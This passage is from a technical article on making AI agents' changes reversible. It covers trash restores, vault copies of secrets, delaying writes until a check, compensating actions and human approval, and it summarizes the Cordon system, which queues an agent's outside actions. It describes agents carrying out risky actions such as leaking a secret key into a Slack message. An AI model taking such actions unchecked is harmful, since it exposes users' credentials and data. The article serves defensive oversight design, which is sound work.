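The new version of the Model Context Protocol also removed sessions. According to *Key Changes* (2026), a server that needs to connect several calls now issues a handle, which the client passes back as an ordinary argument. A deletion tool could therefore return a handle that a matching restore tool accepts. But this would be the server's own convention, so the builder would have to program the harness to use it.

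An organization that runs both the server and the harness can add the restore class to the tool's `_meta` field, which accepts custom entries such as `com.example/restore-class`. Off-the-shelf clients would ignore the entry.

Researchers have paid little attention to reversal as well. The survey *Always-On Agents* classified 435 works and found that they focus more on accumulating and retrieving state than on recovering it. It calls rollback "the rarest capability" in the life cycle of an agent's state. Rollback here includes reversing changes to an agent's own memories, so work on reversing outside effects is at most part of that category. The survey describes its collection as a map of the field, not a full census, and the number of papers on a feature is only weak evidence of how many products have it.

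### Responses in order of preference

If the harness can't save a usable before-image, it has other ways to protect the user:

| Response | What it achieves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's own history or trash | Usually returns the exact old state | Limited retention, sometimes a fee |
| A copy held by the owner | Returns the old value if the copy is current | Someone has to keep it current |
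| Delaying the write until a check | Can stop a bad write before it happens | Waiting, and later steps may need the result |
| A compensating action | Counteracts the effect, but leaves traces | Development, testing and possible fees |
| Human approval | May stop a bad write | People's time and attention |
| Refusal | Keeps the old state | The task stays unfinished |

The first two responses rank highest because they can restore the old state. A delay ranks above a compensating action because it can prevent the harm altogether. Approval alone provides no way to restore the old state if the person makes a mistake. A harness can combine several of these responses, for example by delaying a write while someone looks for a copy.

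If the provider keeps deleted records in a trash folder, restoring one often preserves its identifier and links. The read-back test should confirm this. The harness should save the record's identifier and the date when the provider will permanently delete it, and the agent shouldn't have permission to empty the trash.

The owner's copy of a secret is usually in a password manager or a secrets vault. It is safest to save the new value in the vault first, as a new version, and then copy it to GitHub. The harness then needs to keep only the vault's name for the secret and the old version number, so its records contain no secret values. Nobody can compare the vault's copy with GitHub's directly, but if GitHub's `updated_at` is much later than the vault's last change, the vault's copy may be out of date. A restored token won't work if the service that issued it has since cancelled it.

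Some companies sell backups designed for agents. In August 2025, the security company Rubrik released a "rewind" feature that it says can roll back unwanted changes by agents to files, databases, configurations and code repositories. Rubrik's Devvret Rishi told IT Brew that the feature takes snapshots of environments the company already monitors, and warned that bank transfers and actions outside the customer's control are harder to undo. The article cites no independent test of these claims. A buyer should run the read-back test with the product on the services the agent will use. For example, a backup tool that reads GitHub through the documented interface can't copy a secret's value either.

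### Cordon: holding outside actions until a check

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, describe a system that delays an agent's outside actions until it has checked the task as a whole. In one of their examples, an agent investigating an outage reads a log that contains a secret key, summarizes the log and prepares a Slack message for the team. Each call looks reasonable, but the message could reveal the key. Cordon handles such a task as follows:

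1. It intercepts every tool call and records which earlier results each new one depends on.
2. It makes local changes in a separate copy of the workspace. The agent can read its own changes there, but the real files stay the same.
3. It puts outside actions, such as the Slack message, in a queue called an outbox.
4. It checks the local changes, the queued actions and the agent's permissions together. A message derived from the log fails if the agent has no authority to send secrets to that channel.
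5. If the check passes, Cordon applies the local changes and sends the approved actions. Otherwise it discards both.

The researchers tested Cordon on 45 workflows, each containing a risky action. Without protection, the agent carried out all 45 actions. Defences modelled on existing methods stopped 14 beforehand, detected five afterward and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45. But the researchers built the workflows themselves around five kinds of risk, so the result doesn't show how often Cordon would miss other kinds. On parts of two ordinary benchmarks, the agent did about as well with Cordon as without it.

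When every approval request from Cordon was granted, the average task took 31.35 s, compared with 25.55 s without Cordon, a 22.7% increase that includes the wait for approval. Excluding that wait, tasks were about a quarter shorter with Cordon than without it, partly because it stopped some risky runs early. Harmless tasks probably wouldn't be shortened in this way. The figures imply a wait of roughly 12 s per task, but a person who reads each change carefully could take much longer.

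Delaying an action works best when the agent doesn't need its result straight away. If the agent creates a customer and then adds an order, the order needs a customer number that the service assigns only after the first request goes through. A delay also gives other people more time to change the data, so the harness should make the write conditional on the data being unchanged, if the service allows it.

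Cordon can't take back an action once it has left the outbox. After a crash, it resends an action only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed. Chen and colleagues limit their guarantees to operations that pass through Cordon and have effects it can observe, which excludes some plugins and changing services.

Delaying the write to a GitHub secret gives the harness time to try the new token before overwriting the old one. If the new token doesn't work, the harness can cancel the write. The delay doesn't reveal the secret's old value.

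### Compensation, approval and refusal

A compensating action can refund a payment or cancel an order, but the payment stays on the customer's statement and the warehouse may already have shipped the goods. Someone also has to write and test a compensating action for each operation. The harness needs to save whatever that action will require, such as the payment's reference number, as soon as the service returns it. *Planarian*'s proxy rejects calls it can't compensate.

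Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC told IT Brew that a predictable script should handle critical changes such as database updates. The script can also create an "undo file" that contains the original state or the exact inverse operation. To save the original state, the script must still be able to read all of it.

For operations with no way back, a person should decide. The current Model Context Protocol (2026) specification recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call, but doesn't require it. The request for approval should state what the user could lose:

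```
Replace the secret DEPLOY_TOKEN in acme/shop?
Last changed:  2 August 2026
Old value:     GitHub does not return it
Other copy:    none found in the team's vault
```

Approvals add a lot of time if the harness requests them too often. At 12 s per request, approving all 60 writes in the example session would take 12 minutes, more than twice as long as the 306 s session. Requesting approval only for the six writes to the secret would take 72 s.

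If nobody is available to approve an operation that is not restorable, the harness should refuse it. About 17% of users rule out changes from the start by enabling GitHub's read-only mode, according to the Model Context Protocol blog post.

Before refusing, the harness can look for a way to do the job without overwriting anything. The agent could save the new token as `DEPLOY_TOKEN_2` and edit the workflow file to use it. The old secret stays in place, and because the workflow file is in Git, the user can switch back by restoring one line.
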